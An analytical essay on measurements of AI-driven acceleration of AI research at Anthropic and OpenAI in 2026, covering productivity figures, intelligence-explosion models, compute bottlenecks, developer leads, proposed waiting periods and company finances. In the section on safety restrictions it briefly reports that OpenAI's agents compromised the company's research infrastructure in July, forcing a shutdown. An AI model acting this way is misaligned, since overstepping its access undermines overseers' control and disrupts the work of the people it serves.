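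Anthropic's public and private estimates were close but gave different impressions. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

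### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has reported its own measurements in two posts. In the first, on 6 September 2026, it said its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it produces. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

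The second post, on 18 November, showed further growth, with an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in October, according to The Rundown AI. The median researcher's daily use, valued at customer prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. This dollar value grew about fourfold while running time less than doubled, perhaps because researchers moved to more expensive models.

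OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish a task with no human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

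In the six months before the September post, researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The unaided rate therefore understates what a researcher and an agent can do together. But it is the better guide to the autonomy premium, because an agent that needs help in its fifth hour can't be left to work overnight.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed over the year. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If routine tasks rise from 20% to 60% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 22% to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, which would have the opposite effect and hide some of the agents' improvement. The September success rates also leave out tasks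 whose outcome was unclear, and these may be the ones agents handle worst.

High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents produced in August. Researchers interviewed for the November post complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement, and they said people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

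### Why more activity is not the same as more progress

The measures closest to daily work show the largest increases. OpenAI reports in *How agents are transforming work* that its researchers' median use of Codex was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it produced eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. The baselines differ, so the numbers below are only roughly comparable.

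| What people measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Codex output used by the median OpenAI researcher | 56 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of how much faster AI makes their own work | 12 times |
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times |
| Rate of improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times |

Some of the gain from using agents is lost at each step toward an improved model. An agent may run for hours and produce nothing useful. It may write more code than a person would have, or write code for an experiment that fails. Even if the experiment succeeds, its result may have to wait for a training run and may not carry over to larger models.

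Extra experiments also tend to be less valuable than the ones researchers were already running. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people now run experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. They had judged these ideas not worth that time, so doubling the number of experiments should yield less than twice as many discoveries, unless researchers are bad at guessing which ideas will work.

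Anthropic says the eightfold figure for code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from it that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Other METR staff disagree. The result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. For example, if code contributes to research output as capital does to output in Solow's model, with an exponent of one third, eight times the code gives twice the research. If half of the new code is padding, research output rises by only 59%.

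Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's 12-fold figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. In an earlier review, METR (2026) gave little weight to an Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Today's agents are far better, but people may still misjudge the gain.

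Some claims also leave unclear what has sped up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test of a fourfold gain and considers a gain that large very unlikely. To pass, Anthropic would have to value its AI systems as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. OpenAI asked 101 people a similar question, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person is about 1.67 times as productive. This 67% gain happens to match the one calculated from METR's estimates, but the OpenAI figure comes from a hypothetical question about staff and does not directly measure how fast models improve.

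Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI does. By its measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long people would spend on them, so many trivial tasks can't inflate it. However, Claude supplies some of the ratings, and handing over a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make a company progress a quarter faster.

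More output also takes more checking. In October OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. If agents produce candidate improvements to AI models at a similar rate, testing which ones work may take up much of the time researchers save.

### What safety restrictions did to OpenAI's research

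OpenAI's agents also interrupted its training work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release.

Such accidents can use up an autonomy premium quickly. If agents make research 67% faster, a complete two-week stop cancels the extra progress from about three weeks of normal work. OpenAI's pause covered only part of its research, so the loss was smaller.

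A second set of restrictions followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra, then one of OpenAI's newest models, might have critical cyber capabilities. Researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

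These percentages imply that for every 100 chips on Astra before the restrictions, about 293 were on other models. A week later, about 41 were on Astra and 343 on other models, so the total had fallen by only about 2%.

The restrictions therefore moved research to other models without leaving many chips idle. It is less clear how much they slowed progress. Researchers may learn little about improving the strongest model from experiments on a weaker one, and OpenAI did not measure the value of the redirected experiments. Most of Astra's computing between 20 July and 6 August had gone to testing the new safeguards, so some of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests. Even so, a company that restricts its most dangerous model can continue the rest of its research, so caution slows research less than the fall in Astra's computing alone would suggest.

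### Agents given an open research question

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is the strongest evidence against a broad speed-up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. They gave AI agents these questions, thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power, and six days to work. The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as a human study but can't look up the answer.

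The authors rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews pointed out problems, they mostly added caveats to their existing findings. They weren't short of money or time, since both finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent and hours left.

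Two papers are too few to establish how often agents would fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers are well known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, so they invited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the disagreements. A reader also pointed out that the study tested both the model and a particular scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold may have partly caused the poor budgeting and early stopping, which would then be easier to fix than poor judgement.

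The agents' failures were in the parts of research that people at OpenAI still did in 2026. But the evidence is a few months old, and researchers' accounts of Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that agents have since begun to help with ideas too.

### How the results can all be right

Agents that fail at open-ended research could still double the pace at which a company improves its models. Suppose 60% of the time needed to improve a model goes on well-defined work, such as writing code and watching training runs, and agents make that part ten times faster. The remaining 40% takes as long as before, so the whole process takes 46% of the original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if agents did the well-defined part instantly, the process would be only 2.5 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require agents to help with the judgement they lacked in the shadow evaluations.

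METR's estimate is also narrow because it measures progress on well-specified tasks, where developers can improve models fastest. Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmark scores with OpenAI's internal results suggests that such tasks exaggerate what agents can do in real work. But benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration only if the gap between them and real work has been widening, since exaggerating ability by a constant factor wouldn't change the measured rate of progress.

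The two companies' researchers also used agents for different tasks from those in the shadow evaluations. OpenAI's researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, and they can take over when it struggles. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to produce a whole paper by themselves. A 46% success rate on chosen tasks is therefore compatible with no successes in two complete projects.

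Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so some of those experiments might have happened without agents. METR's conclusion about training compute applies only to Anthropic, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more chips for small experiments.

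A better method that is open to every developer can speed up AI progress without giving any one of them a lead, whether or not agents helped to develop it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Many developers now build such models.

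The evidence supports the claim that AI speeds up well-defined research, but the size of the gain is uncertain. A reasonable range for Anthropic is 20% to 100%. The evidence for treating the 8-fold and 12-fold figures as measures of progress is much weaker. Whether even the smaller gain could keep compounding depends on how much harder further improvements become.

### Measures that would narrow the range

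*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes several measures that companies could track, because benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI automates. One is the capital share of research spending, which is the fraction spent on computing power and other equipment rather than people. A rising share could mean that agents are replacing researchers' labour, but the share would also rise if a company trained larger models, so companies need to track spending on running agents separately.

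Another measure is how researchers spend their time. If agents have taken over most of the coding, researchers should spend less time on it and more on choosing ideas and checking results. If checking takes up all the time saved on coding, the company has gained little. Repeated surveys or work logs could show this without revealing the company's technical secrets. OpenAI's November post already covers researchers' time and the cost of agents relative to staff.

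The proposed measures also include incidents in which AI systems subvert the people or controls overseeing them. Together, the measures are meant to show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work. A research lead may be worth less than it appears if such incidents are increasing, as OpenAI's shutdown in July showed. Anthropic has proposed publishing how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates its compute, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

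A controlled trial would isolate the effect of agents most directly. A company could give a new model to a random half of its research teams a month before the rest, then compare what each group contributed to the next training run. Because teams share code and ideas, the late group would benefit from the early group's work, so the trial would probably understate the gain.

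## Whether faster AI research keeps accelerating and widens a developer's lead

Research agents that double a company's pace of research provide a one-time gain unless the models they help build raise the pace again. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own improvement, while others reserve it for strong feedback. Recursive self-improvement has already begun under the looser definition.

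The feedback loop works mainly through software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods that improve AI without more or better chips. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 agents, each as good as a human researcher. If the agents find a way to work as well with half the computing power, the company can run 20,000 of them on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for the next improvement. A new chip factory takes years to build, but the company can use better software almost immediately.

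In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and an agent uses roughly 500,000 to do a researcher's day of work. The estimate assumes that expert-level agents cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI leaves no computing power for customers.

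### When progress speeds up

More researchers speed up progress, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. A standard equation from the economics of innovation includes both effects:

growth rate of software = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

E is research effort and A is software quality. Lambda (λ) measures how much research speeds up when effort increases, and beta (β) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles.

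Suppose r is 1.4. Doubling research effort raises the pace of progress, and the pace falls back to its old level only after software has doubled 1.4 times. If AI does all the research, one doubling of software doubles research effort again. This happens before the pace has fallen back to its old level, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the pace falls back before software has doubled once, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

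Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that r was probably above one. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues average their results and assume that software alone now doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The last row of the table shows this case, and the other rows use invented values with the same starting pace.

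| λ and β | r | Time for nine doublings of software | Final pace compared with today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 1.00 | 0.7 | 107 months | 0.15 times |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.0 | 41 months | The same |
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 1.4 | 25 months | 3.5 times |
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.4 | 17 months | 11 times |

By the end of the last case, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The row above it has the same r but much less acceleration, so r shows whether progress speeds up but not how quickly. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work.

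### How reliable the estimates are

Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r in three areas are 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2, so only the third is entirely above one. They measured research effort by counting published authors, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from computing power, which grew rapidly over the same period. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains only when developers train big models. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower.

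The data also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one. Most estimates of r could also be too low because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training and treat one brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones.

The time needed to train new models could also limit acceleration. In the 17-month case, the ninth doubling takes two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more, so developers would have to find most of the later gains by improving existing models. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed for each cycle of AI improving AI rapidly approaches zero. If a new generation arrived every three months and improved on the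 last by a factor of two, then four, then eight, growth would be faster than exponential but would still be finite at any given date.

### When experiments run short of computing power

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and adding agents doesn't add chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, the usual formula is:

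research output = [½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/compute + 0.5/labour). If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and output approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so unlimited labour can only double research output.

| Research labour | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
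|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The ceiling depends on the weights too. If compute had a weight of one fifth, unlimited labour could raise output fivefold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software improvements alone could produce explosive growth. If the elasticity is above one, r must exceed one. If the elasticity equals one, r times labour's weight must exceed one. With equal weights, r must therefore be above two, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If the elasticity is below one, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

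### Two opposite results from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data on wages, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to staff. Their main model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely. A second model gives −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

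The results conflict because the two models measure compute differently. The first uses units of computing power, which became much cheaper. The second uses experiments close to the size of the most advanced AI models, which became more expensive because those AI models grew so quickly. For example, if the price of computing fell tenfold while the largest AI models needed 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment would cost ten times more. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. Buying much more of something as it gets cheaper suggests that it can replace staff, whereas spending more on it as it gets more expensive suggests that the company can't do without it.

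More efficient software doesn't remove this second kind of bottleneck, because developers use the compute they save to train better models, and the experiments have to grow with those models. It matters more whether small experiments can predict what will work at full size. If a run one thousandth as large gives a reliable answer, a developer can test 1,000 ideas with the compute of one full-size run. But a fixed ratio of 1,000 only raises the limit on how fast research can go. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are smaller relative to the full-size model.

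The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes an extreme form of the bottleneck, in which progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of time horizons. The model gives a useful lower bound for software progress, but it can't count as evidence against an intelligence explosion because its assumption rules one out.

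### What a doubled pace implies

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute provided a third of the earlier progress and its growth hasn't changed, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If compute provided half, software has to improve three times as fast.

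To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in software progress. She assumes an elasticity of substitution of one with equal weights, so research output rises with the square root of labour. The speedup therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her labour estimate to perhaps ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every day outside the company. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

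The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's informal staff polls, but those polls are weak evidence. The squaring also makes the estimate very sensitive to how much AI contributed. If AI raised the pace by only about 23%, the low end of METR's range, the same steps imply about twice as much labour before the adjustment for harder ideas.

Six weeks before Cotra's post, Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each improvement now leads to only 10–20% as much further improvement, so the loop adds 11–25% in total to the original gain and then fades. Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's November report has since weakened that argument. His point that better AI may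 be needed just to maintain the pace is harder to dismiss, because Cotra's own calculation depends on it. Naam sees it as a reason why more labour may not produce runaway progress, although Cotra treats it as a sign of how much labour AI already supplies.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between them. He thinks Anthropic's results count against the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But they don't test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that compute limits research to several times today's pace. If AI didn't cause the acceleration, then unless hiring or the growth of experimental compute sped up a lot, research must have become easier, which would itself strengthen the loop. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but says it "could still go either way".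 Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Even if r is below one, full automation could bring a large one-time jump in the pace of research.

### Three months alone with a better model

An acceleration that every developer shares does not automatically help the leader. Suppose two developers are level, and one finishes a model that doubles its research speed. During the three months it has the model to itself, it makes progress that would have taken six months at the old pace. Its rival makes only three months' worth, so the leader is ahead by three months of progress at the old pace. The rival then gets a similar model, perhaps because the leader starts selling its own. At the doubled speed, the rival can make those three months of progress in six weeks. The leader keeps advancing at the same speed,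 so the rival stays six weeks behind.

Now suppose each new model doubles research speed again, and the leader always has it alone for three months.

| Model | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at the original pace | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Second | 9 | 2.25 months |
| Third | 21 | 2.6 months |
| Fourth | 45 | 2.8 months |

The advantage in progress keeps growing, but the lead in time never passes three months. In general, if each model multiplies research speed by m:

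new lead in time = old lead ÷ m + period of exclusive use × (1 − 1/m)

This is a weighted average of the old lead and the period of exclusive use, so the lead in time grows from one generation to the next only if the leader keeps the new model to itself for longer than its current lead. A developer could do this for a while by withholding its models from customers, or by concealing the kinds of discoveries its rival previously learned from.

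A follower that builds everything itself gets an equivalent model only when its own research reaches the same point. The leader therefore has exclusive use of its model for a period equal to its existing lead, and the lead in time stays constant, like the gap between Kokotajlo's two cars. This holds whether r is above or below one, because the follower later goes through the same acceleration or slowdown. To extend its lead in time, the leader has to do research faster than the follower would with the same model, for instance by buying more compute.

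A developer's lead can become far more powerful even if it stays the same length in time. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a three-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. If progress is ten times faster, the same lead makes it about 100 times as efficient. A leader that wanted to use its advantage against the follower might need only those three months.

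These numbers also give a feedback rate for the lead in capability, equal to the growth rate of software times λ − β. For Chan and colleagues' figures, that is about 0.72 a year at the starting pace, above the top of the range in RAND's simulations. A follower that could close about half of the gap each year by copying would roughly cancel this feedback. The figure applies only if AI does all the research and a lack of compute doesn't slow the research. If r is below one, the feedback rate is negative, and the gap in capability shrinks even without copying.

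### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow this loop without stopping it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could lengthen the wait.

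Research continues during the wait, but with the older model. If the new model would double research speed, the developer loses 60 days of progress at the old pace during a 60-day wait, which it makes up in 30 days once it can use the model. Each 60-day wait therefore delays the next generation by 30 days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. These delays add up, so four 60-day waits put the developer 120 days behind. If each model would raise research speed by only 20%, a 60-day wait would delay the next generation by ten days.

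More detailed simulations give similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), and they note that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes, in the rule's favor, that it covers every small improvement. If it covers only large jumps, developers could avoid much of the delay by improving their models in small steps.

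Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version by itself. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. One critic, the mathematician Olle Häggström, compares it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

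A 60-day wait has more effect as research speeds up, because a 60-day-old model is then further behind the newest one. If the rule covered every improvement, each cycle of the loop would also take at least 60 days, which would rule out the kind of explosion Ord describes. A limit on the share of compute that developers can spend on research would work sooner. For this reason, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) would ideally combine the two.

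The wait's effect on a lead depends on who has to obey it. If it applies equally to two developers that build their own models, both slow down and the lead in time stays the same. But the wait reduces the advantage of early access to a model. In the three-month example, suppose the wait starts when training ends and also covers rivals who buy the model. With a 60-day wait, the leader has the model to itself for only one month of research, and its lead falls from six weeks to two weeks. With a 90-day wait, that lead disappears.

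A rival not bound by the rule would start to catch up. If each model doubles research speed, a leader that waits 90 days loses 45 days of its lead per generation. American models' average seven-month lead over Chinese ones would be gone after five generations, or after seven if the wait were 60 days.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down without falling behind because its advantage in compute is larger than its lead in AI models. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. It could then work at little more than half its full speed and still keep pace. Parrack warns that the United States can't rely on its lead of a few months in AI models if China can steal those models or the secrets behind them.

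## Revenue reinvested in computing power

A lead in compute is expensive to keep, because chips age and rivals can buy newer ones that do more for the same money. AI companies pay for it partly by selling agents. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers' token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A developer can spend that revenue on compute, train a better model and sell more agents. RAND's model represents this loop as hardware purchases funded by higher income.

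Sales have grown very quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% at Anthropic, which means that its customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can spend

Anthropic's results come from a stock-market filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from news reports. Its revenue is from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and its operating loss is from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

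| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Operating costs covered by revenue | 97% | 48% |

Anthropic therefore paid for almost all of its operations out of revenue, and its costs included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI's revenue covered only about half of its costs. Investors' money had to cover most of the rest, though some costs, such as shares given to staff, also used no cash.

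Anthropic's future bills are much larger. It has committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Another $378 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also mentions an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments not included in the $895.4 billion.

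Outside capital can cover much of what Anthropic must pay by the end of 2030. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its first public share sale and a private placement then raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Together, these sums equal about 60% of the payments due. The rest depends on revenue, and Anthropic told investors "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". If growth stopped, the company would still owe the money, and its lead in compute could become a financial burden.

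Google, by contrast, can fund AI from businesses that were profitable long before Gemini. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, mostly from advertising, and doesn't report separate profits for its Gemini models. Even this funding has limits, since capital spending by Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Google also earns money from a rival's growth, because Anthropic's commitments include about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud.

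### How investors fund followers

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. A year earlier, OpenAI's had been about two and a half times Anthropic's. OpenAI's early lead in revenue did not compound, partly because investors funded a smaller company that they expected to grow.

Investors are still funding several competitors at once. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To raise $100 billion, it would have to sell 8% of the company, whereas Anthropic would have to sell 6.7% at its IPO valuation. Anthropic's advantage in raising money is therefore small, but it could grow if investors lost confidence in a competitor. Axios' *AI's compute wars*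 (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares.

### What more training compute buys

Like Waymo's driving models, language models improve along a power law as training compute grows. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It can't fall below 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Raising training compute from 10^20 to 10^22 operations lowers the loss from 2.55 to 2.12. The next hundredfold increase lowers it to 1.90, and the one after that to 1.80. Halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes about 90 times as much compute.

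This makes the revenue loop weak at the training step. If a company has 10% more revenue than its rival and buys 10% more training compute, the part of its model's loss above the floor is only 1.5% lower. For the revenue lead to compound through training alone, that improvement would have to bring in more than 10% extra revenue. This might happen if nearly every customer chose the best model, however narrow its advantage, but it would be less likely if customers also cared about price or already had an agent that worked well enough.

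### Whether cheap models catch up

Gundlach and colleagues ask what happens if one developer's training budget grows 3.57-fold every year while another's stays at $1,000. By "meek" models they mean those of the developer on the fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the other's 14-fold. Their equation gives these results:

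| Year | Growing budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Richer model's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer keeps multiplying its budget. By year ten, that developer spends 336,000 times as much as the other but has less than half of its peak advantage. Under an older estimate of the power law, with a smaller exponent, the peak comes after about ten years. Both times are counted from when the fixed budget is still enough to train one of the best models, so a developer that froze a large budget today would fall further behind for several years before it began to catch up.

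The argument depends on every developer having the same algorithms. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, the meek developer's effective compute grows more slowly and convergence takes longer. The argument also depends on both models being trained to predict the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure what happens when AI systems learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as most leading models now partly do.

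They found mixed evidence for convergence in actual models. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run, the best had come much closer to the best models regardless of price. When they compared models by size, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

### Why small errors matter on long jobs

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, gives the best reply to the convergence argument. It shows that the gap can close on one measure of capability while it widens on another.

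Suppose a job consists of many steps, and one mistake at any step ruins it. The longest job an agent can finish half the time is then about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That is 69 steps for an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and 138 for one that makes a mistake on 0.5%. Customers would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.5% success on a single step, but on a 69-step job the two agents succeed 50% and 71% of the time.

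If the error rate per step is proportional to the loss above the floor, the losses in the table imply that the richer developer's agent can manage jobs 1.8 times as long as the meek developer's in year three and seven times as long in year ten, even though the gap in loss shrinks by more than half over that period. The exact ratios are unreliable because real agents can notice and correct some mistakes.

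In this model, developers eventually converge on any measure with a ceiling, such as the success rate on a fixed task. They also converge on a measure without a ceiling if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. Job length grows much faster than that, so the richer developer stays ahead on job length.

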